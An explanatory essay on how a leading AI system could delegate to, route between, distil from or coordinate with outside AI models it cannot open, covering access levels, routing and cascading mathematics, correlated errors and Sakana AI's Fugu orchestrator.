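# How a dominant AI system could work with AI systems it cannot directly access

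## What it means to work with an AI system one cannot open

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training rather than from rules written by a programmer. These numbers are called weights, and a large language model, which reads and writes text, typically has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, copy it, examine what happens inside it and train it further. The companies with the strongest models mostly keep the weights on their own machines and charge customers to use the model. Customers type into a website or app, or write software that sends requests to the model and receives replies through an API (application programming interface).

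An agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal. To renew a permit, an agent might find the right form, fill it in, read the error message that comes back and correct the entry that caused it. Many models write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before giving an answer. The company running the model may show customers the whole trace, a summary or none of it.

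The software that calls an AI model through an API can itself be an AI system. It is a dominant system if it is well ahead of all other AI systems in ability, resources or control of the channels through which anyone reaches them. The model it calls is an outside system if another party runs it and the dominant system can neither read nor change its weights and code. The dominant system may still be able to give the outside system work, learn from its answers or make a deal with it. Which of these it can do depends on what its dominance consists of and how much of the outside system it can reach.

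### Three senses of "dominant"

The plainest sense of dominance is a lead in ability, where one system does better than every other across most tasks. Such a lead is hard to measure because models are good at different things, and a test can't distinguish the best models once they score near 100%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests statistically into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The units are arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Differences between scores can still be compared with the pace of progress. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a lead of seven points is equivalent to roughly six months of progress at that pace.

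The AI system with the highest overall score can still trail a rival in one subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the combined index when Lee broke down its score by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The leading system could therefore have had good reason to send some of its programming work to a rival.

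Market power, unlike a lead in ability, means being able to raise prices, refuse customers or dictate terms without losing business to a competitor. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on Epoch's index when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, yet Anthropic priced it 20% below GPT-6 Astra, during what *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes as price wars. A seller whose customers had no alternative would have little reason to do that. A low price can be an attempt to gain market power later, but a company that already had it would not need to try. Conversely, a mediocre assistant built into every phone in a country would have no lead in ability, but other companies' systems might have to go through it to reach anyone there.

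The strongest sense of dominance is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else can catch up with its holder or stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom connects such a lead with a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. An agency with a decisive lead in AI could create a singleton by using that lead to hold everyone else back, but it could also choose not to, so a decisive advantage does not necessarily lead to a singleton.

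A singleton can exist without an AI that has a lead. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another and can detect cheats. A singleton could also contain many independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, citing the long trend from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak support for a forecast about AI, since no international body has ever had either of the two powers. Bostrom also writes that wide use of cryptography could make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control.

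Under Bostrom's definition of a singleton, a world government would not count as one if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth. By the same reasoning, a dominant AI system is not a singleton if it faces an outside system that it can neither control nor safely ignore. A singleton could presumably take over the machines that run the outside system, so leaving its weights alone would be a choice. Lack of access therefore mainly constrains dominant systems that are not singletons.

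### Where the leading systems stand

As of early December 2026, no AI system is dominant in any of the three senses. Fable 5.2 came out with a record score of 174 on Epoch's index, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Five points is a little over four months of progress at the recent rate. Within days, by 17 November, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names these two models as the top of the index. Hong tried both, and four other models, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

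Other measures rank the leaders differently. The most recent comparison of the newest models, from 26 November, is *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). It uses GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks in fields such as chip design, law, finance and biology, and reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, the best model from any other company. Safety filters blocked some of the tasks, which lowered the top two scores somewhat. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first in the week of 16 to 22 November with 1527 points and Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1503, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 24-point gap means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model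 about 53% of the time.

The hard tasks probably matter more than the votes for judging dominance. Kan and colleagues make a related point about Twitter, where many users had been praising Google's Gemini 4 Neon and criticizing GPT-6.2 Astra. They argue that most influencers there do not work on problems hard enough to test the limits of the best models, so opinion on the site reflects how pleasant a model is to work with more than how capable it is. Arena's votes may have the same problem. But even on GDPx, the top two models belong to competing companies, and both fail at least four tasks in five.

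Long leads have been rare as well. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, by Epoch AI's count. The leading models are further ahead of open-weight models, whose makers publish the weights or plan to. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57, and the best open-weight model 46. The gap between the top model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12 with the revision. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones. So the nearest thing to dominance now is a small group of companies ahead of everyone else, with no settled leader among them.

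### Levels of access

Auditors, who examine AI systems they did not build, have dealt with limited access for years and have terms for it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them to a system and analyse its outputs. It defines white-box access as full access to the model's weights, activations (the values it computes as it runs) and gradients (which show how a small change in each weight would alter the result), along with the ability to train the model further.

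"Grey-box" access lies between black-box and white-box access, but its definition varies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses the term for any limited access to a model's inner workings. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, the standing instructions and the records of an agent's actions, but to none of the model's internals. A business that builds another company's model into its own product typically has this second kind of access.

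The table below uses a finer scale, ordered by what the dominant system receives. Most of the named examples come from Epoch AI's list of models, which records how outsiders could access each one.

| Level of access | Example | Delegating work | Imitating | Inspecting | Modifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, unreleased | No | No | No | No |
| Outputs seen second-hand | Transcripts or code that a system's users publish | No | Only from what others happened to ask | Only the behaviour others recorded | No |
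| A user's screen | Grok 4.3 Beta, hosted without an API | Yes, slowly | Yes, slowly | Behaviour only | No |
| Text through an API | GPT-5.5 | Yes, in bulk | Yes, in bulk | Behaviour, over many planned tests | No |
| An API that also returns token probabilities | Offered or withheld at the provider's choice | Yes, in bulk | Yes, with more information in each reply | Behaviour, plus how the model weighed its options | No |
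| Full weights | GLM-5.2, which anyone can download | Yes, on one's own machines | Yes, or simply by copying | Yes, including the internals | Yes, on one's own copy |

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software then picks one. An ordinary API returns only the picks, so if a model answers "yes", the customer cannot tell whether "yes" had a probability of 99% or 51%. The customer could estimate the probability by repeating the question, but the standard error of an estimate from *n* answers is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), so estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 requests. An API that reports probabilities gives the number in one request, so anyone trying to copy the model's behaviour needs far fewer requests. This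 fits the general rule in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that, leaving resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

Having access to a model only through a screen, rather than an API, matters less than it used to because agents can now operate screens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes a task. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A dominant system with at least that skill could type its questions into another company's website as a person would. Often it would not need to, because companies tend to sell the same model through both an app and an API. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, lists both models as available in the company's own apps and its API.

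If the dominant system has another system's full weights, it has direct access to at least a copy, which it can take apart and retrain. It still cannot alter the copy that somebody else is running, which may have different instructions, private data or further training. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* describes an intermediate arrangement, "de facto white-box" access, in which an outside party can indirectly run any procedure on the model but cannot take the weights away. This might appeal to an owner who wants to prove something about a system without giving it up.

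*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says an advantage of black-box tests is that their results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice. That is true of the service as a whole, but not always of the named model. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks in its index fell back to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. A dominant system that studies an outside system through an API is therefore studying whatever the other company has put behind that API, which may be several models and a filter. Outsiders could not test Fable's sibling, Claude Mythos 5, at all, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

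### Using, interoperating, absorbing and coordinating

"Working with" an outside system can mean four things. Suppose a dominant system plans freight for a large shipping company, and a port authority uses an outside system to assign berths and forecast delays.

*Using* the outside system means sending it a request and taking the result. The freight planner requests the time when a ship due on Tuesday will finish unloading, receives "Thursday noon" and books trucks to match. The port's system needs no information about the planner's aims, and the planner stays in charge of the whole job.

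*Interoperating* means that both systems follow common rules for their messages, so that each can act on what the other sends. For example, when a planning system reports that a ship is late, the port's system can release the berth, offer another and send back a new time, and the planning system can then move the trucks. Engineers do not need to build a link specifically for these two systems, and another port's system could replace this one if it followed the same rules. Common rules do not align the two sides' interests, however, and the port's system could follow the message format perfectly while still giving the best berths to a competitor.

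*Absorbing* means acquiring the outside system's ability. The planner stores a hundred thousand of the port's forecasts with the details of each ship, then trains its own model to reproduce the forecasts, a technique called distillation. Once that model is accurate enough, the planner can stop querying the port's system. But it does not acquire the port's live crane data or the port's legal right to assign a berth.

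*Coordinating* applies when each system makes its own choice and the result for each depends on both choices. Suppose night arrivals would shorten the queues for everyone. If the planner sends ships at night and the port's system keeps night berths open, both gain. If only the planner switches, its ships wait outside a port with no free berth, and if only the port's system switches, the berths stay empty. Each side needs a reason to expect the other to switch, and a good forecast or a common message format is not enough to provide one.

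The four relations also need different amounts of access, and coordination may need the least. Using the port's system takes at least a screen, and interoperating with it in practice takes an API. Absorbing can start from second-hand outputs if enough of them are in circulation. Coordinating could in principle work without any contact, if each system can predict the other well enough. If the port authority shut off its API, the planner would immediately lose the ability to use the system or interoperate with it. The planner would keep the forecasts it had already stored, and it might continue sending its ships at night.

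## Deciding which AI system should do a task

A dominant system that can call on others has to decide which system should do each task. Suppose the freight planner must assign customs codes to thousands of cargo descriptions a day. It runs its own small, cheap model that gets most codes right, and it can also pay for answers from another company's more accurate model.

The planner could divide the work in two ways. In *routing*, a router reads each description and picks one system before any system has answered. In *cascading*, the cheap system answers first, and the expensive one is used only if that answer is doubtful. Both need only black-box access, because they rely on the task, the prices and the answers that come back. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) survey the field in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* and note that commercial services often combine the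 two.

Two early methods shaped later ones. FrugalGPT (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) was a cascade that called models in order from small to large. RouteLLM (2024) was a router that chose between a strong model and a weak one. Both are now mostly of historical interest, and many newer routers choose among a dozen or more models.

### The decision rule

The router should pick the system with the largest value of

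*V* × *p* − *c* − *d*

where *p* is the probability that the system gets this task right, *V* is what a right answer is worth, *c* is the price of the call and *d* is the cost of waiting for it. Say the planner's own model is right 80% of the time at a cost of 1, and the outside system 95% of the time at a cost of 10. The extra 15 points of accuracy are worth 0.15*V* and cost 9 more, so if delay doesn't matter, the outside system is the better choice when a right answer is worth more than 60. But these are averages. On an easy description both systems may be almost certain to succeed, and then the extra 9 buys nothing. A router earns its keep by telling such cases apart.

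*LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule, performance minus a weight times cost, which amounts to dividing through by *V* and ignoring delay. In its tests, the router that came first on general language tasks when only quality counted fell to tenth of eleven when cost had the largest weight. So the planner has to decide how much a right answer is worth before it can tell which router is best.

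Delay can matter as much as price. In *LLMRouterBench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare two models with similar accuracy and cost on a test of tool use. They estimate that one took 262 seconds and the other 32. They knew of no router that weighed accuracy, cost and delay together.

### Estimating success from past results

The planner usually knows the price in advance, so the hard part is estimating *p*. Because the planner can't inspect the outside system, it has to base the estimate on how that system did on earlier tasks.

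The simplest method is to look up similar tasks. Software converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For a new cargo description, a nearest-neighbour router finds, say, the 50 most similar past descriptions and counts how many each system got right. If the outside system got 46 and the small model 45, the estimated gap is two percentage points, and the small model should do the task unless a right answer is worth more than 450.

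When a task has no answer key, a router can learn from preferences. As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, RouteLLM trained a model on votes from the Arena website, then called Chatbot Arena, to predict how likely the strong system was to beat the weak one on a given request. Adding comparisons judged by another language model improved it substantially. *RouteJudge* (Lai, Hu and Ye, 2026) presents a platform that scores the routers themselves by users' blind votes. Such votes would be a poor guide for customs codes, but they are useful for writing or conversation, where a pleasant answer may be just what the customer wants.

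In daily operation, the planner sees only the answer from the system it chose. If it sends only hard descriptions to the outside system, that system's record will look worse than it should. Bandit algorithms handle this by making some choices partly to learn from the results. One of them, LinUCB, predicts how well each system will do and adds a bonus that is larger for systems it has rarely tried on similar tasks. It then picks the system with the highest total, so a rarely tried system gets another chance. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.7% for LinUCB across five benchmarks, against 77.0% for the best of 21 routers. But those benchmarks record every model's answer to every question, so they don't test the situation bandits are designed for, where only the chosen system's answer is visible. Continued exploration would also help if the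 other company replaced the model behind its API without notice.

All of these records contain some luck, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave six models five rewordings of each question and five attempts at each rewording. In 97% of cases on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model that appeared best for a question depended on which attempt they looked at. The figure was 64.5% on the mathematics test MATH-500. A record with one attempt per question is therefore unreliable for judging which model suits that particular question, though averages over many questions are much steadier.

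### A worked cascade, and why shared errors matter

In a cascade, the planner sees the small model's answer before deciding whether to use the outside system. For example, the same two systems could be combined with a free checker that flags 90% of the small model's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The planner would then send every flagged description to the outside system.

Out of 100 descriptions, the small model gets 20 wrong, and the checker flags 18 of these. It also flags 8 of the 80 right answers. So 26 descriptions are sent on, and the average cost across all 100 is 1 + 0.26 × 10 = 3.6. The planner keeps the other 74 answers, of which 72 are right.

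If the two systems' errors are independent, the outside system gets 95% of the 26 right, or 24.7. The cascade is then right on 96.7% of descriptions, which beats the outside system alone at little more than a third of the price. Adding a worse model raises accuracy because the outside system, working alone, would have got 5% of those 72 descriptions wrong.

Now suppose the outside system is right on everything the small model gets right, and on 75% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. The cascade gets all 8 of the needlessly flagged descriptions right but only 13.5 of the other 18, which brings its accuracy to 93.5%. That is 1.5 points below the outside system alone, because the small model is no longer right anywhere the outside system is wrong, and the checker still misses two of the small model's mistakes. But the cascade saves 6.4 per description, so it is still the better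 choice unless a right answer is worth more than about 427.

More generally, if *j* is the share of tasks that both systems get wrong, the cascade is right on a share of 0.975 − 0.8*j*, provided the checker's flags depend only on whether the small model is right. Independent errors give *j* = 0.01. The second case gives *j* = 0.05, the highest possible value, since the outside system is wrong on only 5% of tasks. The cascade does worse than the outside system alone when *j* is above about 0.031.

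How often do real models fail together? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint error rate of two systems with error rates *e*₁ and *e*₂ as

*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ*√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With error rates of 20% and 5%, the break-even point of 0.031 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their text answers. At that level the planner's cascade would do about as well as the outside system alone. Their task was simpler than most and their models had other error rates, so this is a rough guide at best, but it does suggest that assuming independence is too optimistic.

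Choosing a partner from a different company helps only a little. When Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with a second method of reading the internal states. That share depended about as much on the models' individual error rates as on the correlation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. The outside systems good enough to be worth consulting may therefore be the ones most likely to share a dominant system's errors.

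A cascade also concentrates these shared errors. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) points out that the larger model's error rate is higher on the tasks it receives, because the smaller model has kept the easy ones. In the second version of the example, the outside system is wrong on 5% of all descriptions but on about 17% of those the planner sends it. A planner that judged the outside system only by its bills and its results on those descriptions would underrate it.

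The planner therefore shouldn't pass on every task its own model is likely to get wrong. In *Signed Rescue Routing*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead predict the probability of a *rescue*, where the larger model corrects a wrong answer, and of a *harm*, where it replaces a right one. They pass on the tasks with the largest difference between the two probabilities. Their small model answered 61.8% of questions correctly and their larger one 68.9%, with rescues on 12.4% and harms on 5.3%. Passing on half the questions gave 69.4% accuracy. The half-point gain over the larger model is about 13 questions and could easily be luck, but this approach also cost 30% less than passing on every question.

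In a cascade, the cheap model's accuracy can matter less than how well its confidence predicts whether it is right. Among the cascades that *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares, the best first model was Llama 3.1 405B, even though it did worse alone than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (2024) argues that a cascade has no advantage over routing if seeing an answer reveals little more than the question did.

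Nearly all of this evidence comes from question-answering tasks. An agent changes things as it works, so by the time a checker flags a possible error, the cheap agent may already have filed the wrong customs form. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), which studies agents that use websites, splices together separate recorded runs to estimate the effect of passing a task from one agent to another. It is still unknown what a second agent would do with a website that the first had already altered.

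### The perfect-router ceiling

The perfect router, which researchers also call the oracle, is a hypothetical router that sends each task to a system that will get it right, whenever there is one. Its accuracy is one minus the share of tasks that every system gets wrong. In the customs example, this upper limit on accuracy is 99% if errors are independent. If the outside system is right whenever the small model is, the limit is 95%, and routing cannot be more accurate than using the outside system alone.

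*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) shows that the ceiling applies to any method that ends up choosing one of the systems' answers, including cascades and majority votes. The ceiling does not apply to orchestrators such as Fugu and ToolOrchestra, which split a task among several models and can combine their work into an answer none of them wrote.

Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of systems can't determine the ceiling when there are three or more systems. Three systems that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all fail together on a quarter of the tasks or on none. In practice, the strongest models fail together more often than the pairwise correlations suggest. All 67 models in Chen's largest test got the same 5.2% of mathematics problems wrong, while a standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted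 2.3%. However, the 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems.

Even when at least one model in a group has the right answer, it can be hard to pick that answer out. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote among all 15 scored only 84.3%, because the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

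Chance also inflates the ceiling. If two systems each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly and their errors are independent, at least one will be right 75% of the time, but a router that has to pick one in advance can't do better than 50%. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Teng-Ruei Chen, 2026) separates the gain available to a router from the gain due to chance by having three models answer 500 mathematics problems 30 times each. The best model scored 96.1%. Always picking the model with the best record on each problem would have raised this by 1.27 points, and calling all three and keeping any right answer would have added another 0.59. Asking the best model three times did about as well as asking all three models once each.

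These last results suggest that when a dominant system already solves nearly all problems of some kind, weaker outside systems can add little accuracy, though they might still save it money.

### How close real routers come

Lu and colleagues tested 21 routing methods on five 2026 benchmarks, and even the best versions scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router. The average scores of the top five methods were within about a fifth of a point of each other. The nearest-neighbour method was in the top two on every benchmark, so more sophisticated designs brought almost no improvement.

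More training data didn't change this much either. Lu and colleagues expanded one training set tenfold, to about 302,000 questions, used larger text encoders, and trained those encoders for the task. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points on average. They think routers mostly learn which models are good in general, and so miss the questions that only a usually weaker model answers correctly. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with 20 small models. On questions that at most three of the models could answer, two of the leading routers were right less than a quarter of the time.

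Part of the problem may be that the question itself doesn't reveal which model will succeed. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, distinguish what a perfect router could gain from what any router could gain by reading the question alone. With eight small models, the perfect router was 9.7 to 30.7 points ahead of the best single model, depending on the benchmark, and the best real router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of that lead. They add that a router's failure doesn't show how well the best possible router could do. In Josef Chen's tests with 15 stronger models, the best of four routers captured 9% of the available gain, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Another router, GPT-5-mini with a description of every model's strengths, sent every question to the best model overall.

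Commercial routing doesn't guarantee a gain. In Li and colleagues' tests of 13 flagship models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. FrugalGPT struggled to save money without losing accuracy. The commercial service OpenRouter scored 24.7% below the best single model, but it chose from its own set of models, so the gap may not be due to its routing method alone.

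For a planner with a budget, the most useful result may be that a simple table gets much of the benefit of perfect routing. Janghoon Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, gave 14 models from August 2026 the same 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, covering seven types of task such as coding and arithmetic. Lee ran each question twice and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Claude Opus 5, the best single model, got 245 right for $7.69 per run. A perfect router would have got 274. A fixed table that assigned one model to each combination of task type and language got 262, for $3.33.

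Lee tested the table on the same questions used to build it, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. Results also changed in 5.4% of cases when Lee repeated the test with identical settings, so small differences in accuracy are hard to trust. The cost saving is larger and seems more reliable. At least for these models, a router can get most of the information it can use from a task's type and language, such as arithmetic in Hindi.

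### When new models arrive

Companies release new models every few weeks, and a router trained on last month's models may have no data on them. Most routers work only with the models they were trained on, according to *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere* (2026). A table or a nearest-neighbour router is easy to extend because it only needs the new model's results on some of the stored questions. *Federate the Router* (2026) takes a similar approach with a router that groups similar questions. It added three new models by testing them on 10% of the questions and estimating their accuracy and cost in each group, without retraining anything else.

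The test can be very small if the questions are well chosen. In *Breaking Model Lock-in* (2026), the router ZeroRouter assessed a new model from 200 questions. ZeroRouter scored 0.39 on the benchmark's accuracy-first measure when it picked the questions that would reveal the most about the model's abilities, compared with 0.27 when the questions were picked at random.

A router can also start from a written description of a new model, without testing it, but its choices are then less accurate. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) replaced the three models its router used most with three that it had never seen. The router sent 98% of questions to the new models and scored 54.0%, down from 59.3% with the original set. A router trained on the new set scored 60.6%, more than six points higher than the one relying on descriptions alone. A dominant system could easily test each new outside system on a few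 hundred questions, if the company running that system allowed it.

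## Directing several outside systems on one task

A router gives a whole task to one system. An orchestrator divides the task into parts, writes instructions for each part and chooses a system, called a worker, to do it. It also has the results checked and merges them into one answer. Suppose a port closes without warning and the freight planner has to redirect forty ships. It could ask one outside system for the rules at nearby ports, another for the likely delays and a third for new truck bookings, then have a fourth check the combined plan for mistakes.

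Like routing, orchestration needs only black-box access, but it can fail in more ways. The planner might give a worker instructions that omit which ships carry refrigerated goods, or combine three correct answers into a plan that doesn't work.

### One task, step by step

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, sells an orchestrator called Fugu, which customers call through an API as if it were a single model. The company's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. The slower one, Fugu-Ultra, is a language model that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction in ordinary language, the number identifying the model that will carry it out, and an "access list" of earlier steps whose results that model may read. In June 2026 the pool of models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from three competing companies.

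One test task was to set up a server from which other computers could install a Python package. Fugu-Ultra first had GPT-5.5 build the server and confirm that it was reachable. It then had Opus 4.8 list everything that could go wrong with the build. Opus found that GPT-5.5 had used a plain file server instead of software made for distributing packages, had assembled the package by hand in a fragile way, and had configured the operating system so that several commands would fail. Opus also found that the check on the server was invalid because the reply had come from a leftover process. Fugu-Ultra passed these findings back to GPT-5.5, which then completed the build.

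A router that picked GPT-5.5 for this task would presumably have returned the faulty server. Sakana AI chose the example, though, so it shows what the system can do but not how often it does so.

The access lists also keep the workers from copying one another. If every worker can see everything, the first one to act tends to set the direction and the others follow, a problem Sakana AI calls "orchestration collapse". Within one plan, a worker sees another's actions and results only if the access list includes them. Workers do see what happened in earlier rounds of the same conversation, so they don't have to search for the same files again.

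The faster version, called Fugu, is a router that picks one model for each input and passes the input on without writing a plan. In a long task, it picks again at every turn. In one programming task, Fugu picked GPT-5.5 to start merging two versions of a program, then switched to Opus when the versions conflicted. A router that can switch models mid-task gets some of the benefits of orchestration without writing instructions.

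### How Sakana AI trained Fugu and Fugu-Ultra

Both versions build on the company's earlier research. Trinity was a small coordinator that chose a model at each turn and gave it the role of thinker, worker or verifier. Fugu still chooses the model but drops the roles to save time. The Conductor was a language model that learned to write whole plans, and Fugu-Ultra extends it to tasks where the workers use tools.

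Fugu's training had two stages. In the first, Sakana AI ran every model in the pool several times on each of a large set of questions with known answers. It averaged each model's scores on a question and converted the averages into target probabilities:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*r*ⱼ/*τ*) / Σₖ exp(*r*ₖ/*τ*)

Here *r*ⱼ is model *j*'s average score, and the temperature *τ* sets how strongly the target favours the best model. With *τ* = 0.1, for example, averages of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 become probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.1%. Fugu learned to predict these probabilities from the question alone. They carry more information than the best model's name, since they also show that the second model was nearly as good and the third much worse.

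Single questions don't test whether a model can edit files and recover from errors over a long job, so the second stage used whole programming tasks. Sakana AI made many slightly altered copies of Fugu's trainable numbers, ran each copy on these tasks, and moved the numbers towards a weighted average of the most successful copies. This evolutionary method uses only whether each task succeeded, so there is no need to work out which of the many choices along the way caused a failure.

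Fugu-Ultra learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the successful attempts more likely. It wrote several plans for the same question, and software carried them out. A plan earned 0 if the software couldn't read it, 0.5 if it ran but gave a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer was right. Training then compared each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

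If four plans earn 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, their values of *A* are about 0.9, 0.9, −0.3 and −1.5. The two successful plans become more likely, and the probability of the unreadable plan, which earned 0, falls the most.

Neither method requires access to the workers' weights. A dominant system could train an orchestrator the same way for outside systems it cannot access directly, as long as it had tasks with checkable answers and could afford a very large number of calls. It would also have to keep the orchestrator up to date. According to Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu multi-agent system as a model*, it takes roughly two weeks to train and evaluate new versions of Fugu after another company releases a leading model.

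### Results against the best worker

An orchestrator should beat the best model in its pool, since a customer could otherwise just call that model. The margins were small at first. In *Sakana Fugu*, Sakana AI's announcement of the April 2026 beta, fugu-ultra scored 95.1 on GPQA Diamond, against 94.4 for the best of the three models listed beside it. That lead amounts to one or two of the test's 198 questions. Fugu-ultra also led by 93.2 to 92.4 on the programming test LiveCodeBench, and by 54.2 to 53.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software.

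By June the workers were newer and the lead on some tests was larger:

| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best of three workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 93.2 | 92.9 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (harder contests) | 90.8 | 87.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) |
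| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| CharXiv Reasoning (reading charts) | 86.6 | 85.1 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 60.1 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | 20.6 | 21.7 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5) |
| Long Context Reasoning | 73.3 | 74.7 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) |
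| MRCRv2 (finding items in long texts) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

Fugu-Ultra beat the best worker on seven of the eleven tests, tied on one and lost on three. It averaged 74.4, compared with 70.5 for GPT-5.5, the best single model. Using the best worker for each test would have averaged 72.8. A fixed table like the one Lee built for routing could therefore have captured more than half of the gain over GPT-5.5, although it would have to be drawn up without seeing the test results. The plans, checks and merging account for at most the other 1.5 points.

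Even that figure is uncertain, because the scores come from different set-ups. Fugu-Ultra's largest lead is on LiveCodeBench, where Sakana AI fixed a fault in the scoring software that had rejected some valid programs. Sakana AI took the workers' scores from another tester, Vals AI, whose software may not have had the same fix. On SWE-Bench Pro, though, Sakana AI ran its own models with a minimal set of tools and used the scores that the other companies reported for theirs, which could have put Fugu at a disadvantage.

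Sakana AI also ran comparisons with identical set-ups. In one, each system carried out 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model. Fugu-Ultra's average final error was 0.9774, against 0.9781 for the best single model. That gap is smaller than the standard deviation across Fugu-Ultra's three runs (0.0019), so this is effectively a tie. In another, each system wrote a program to find the reading order of old Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered over the page. Fugu-Ultra's program won much more clearly on this very narrow task, scoring 0.776 on 25 pages against 0.642 for the best single model's.

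### Matching a model that the orchestrator can't call

In June, Sakana AI described Fugu-Ultra as level with Claude Fable 5 across a range of tests, though Fable 5 was not in the pool. In July it released version 1.1 with newer workers. *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu* says this version beat Fable 5 on complex coding and reasoning tasks. Its scores were up to 7.9 points higher than those of version 1.0.

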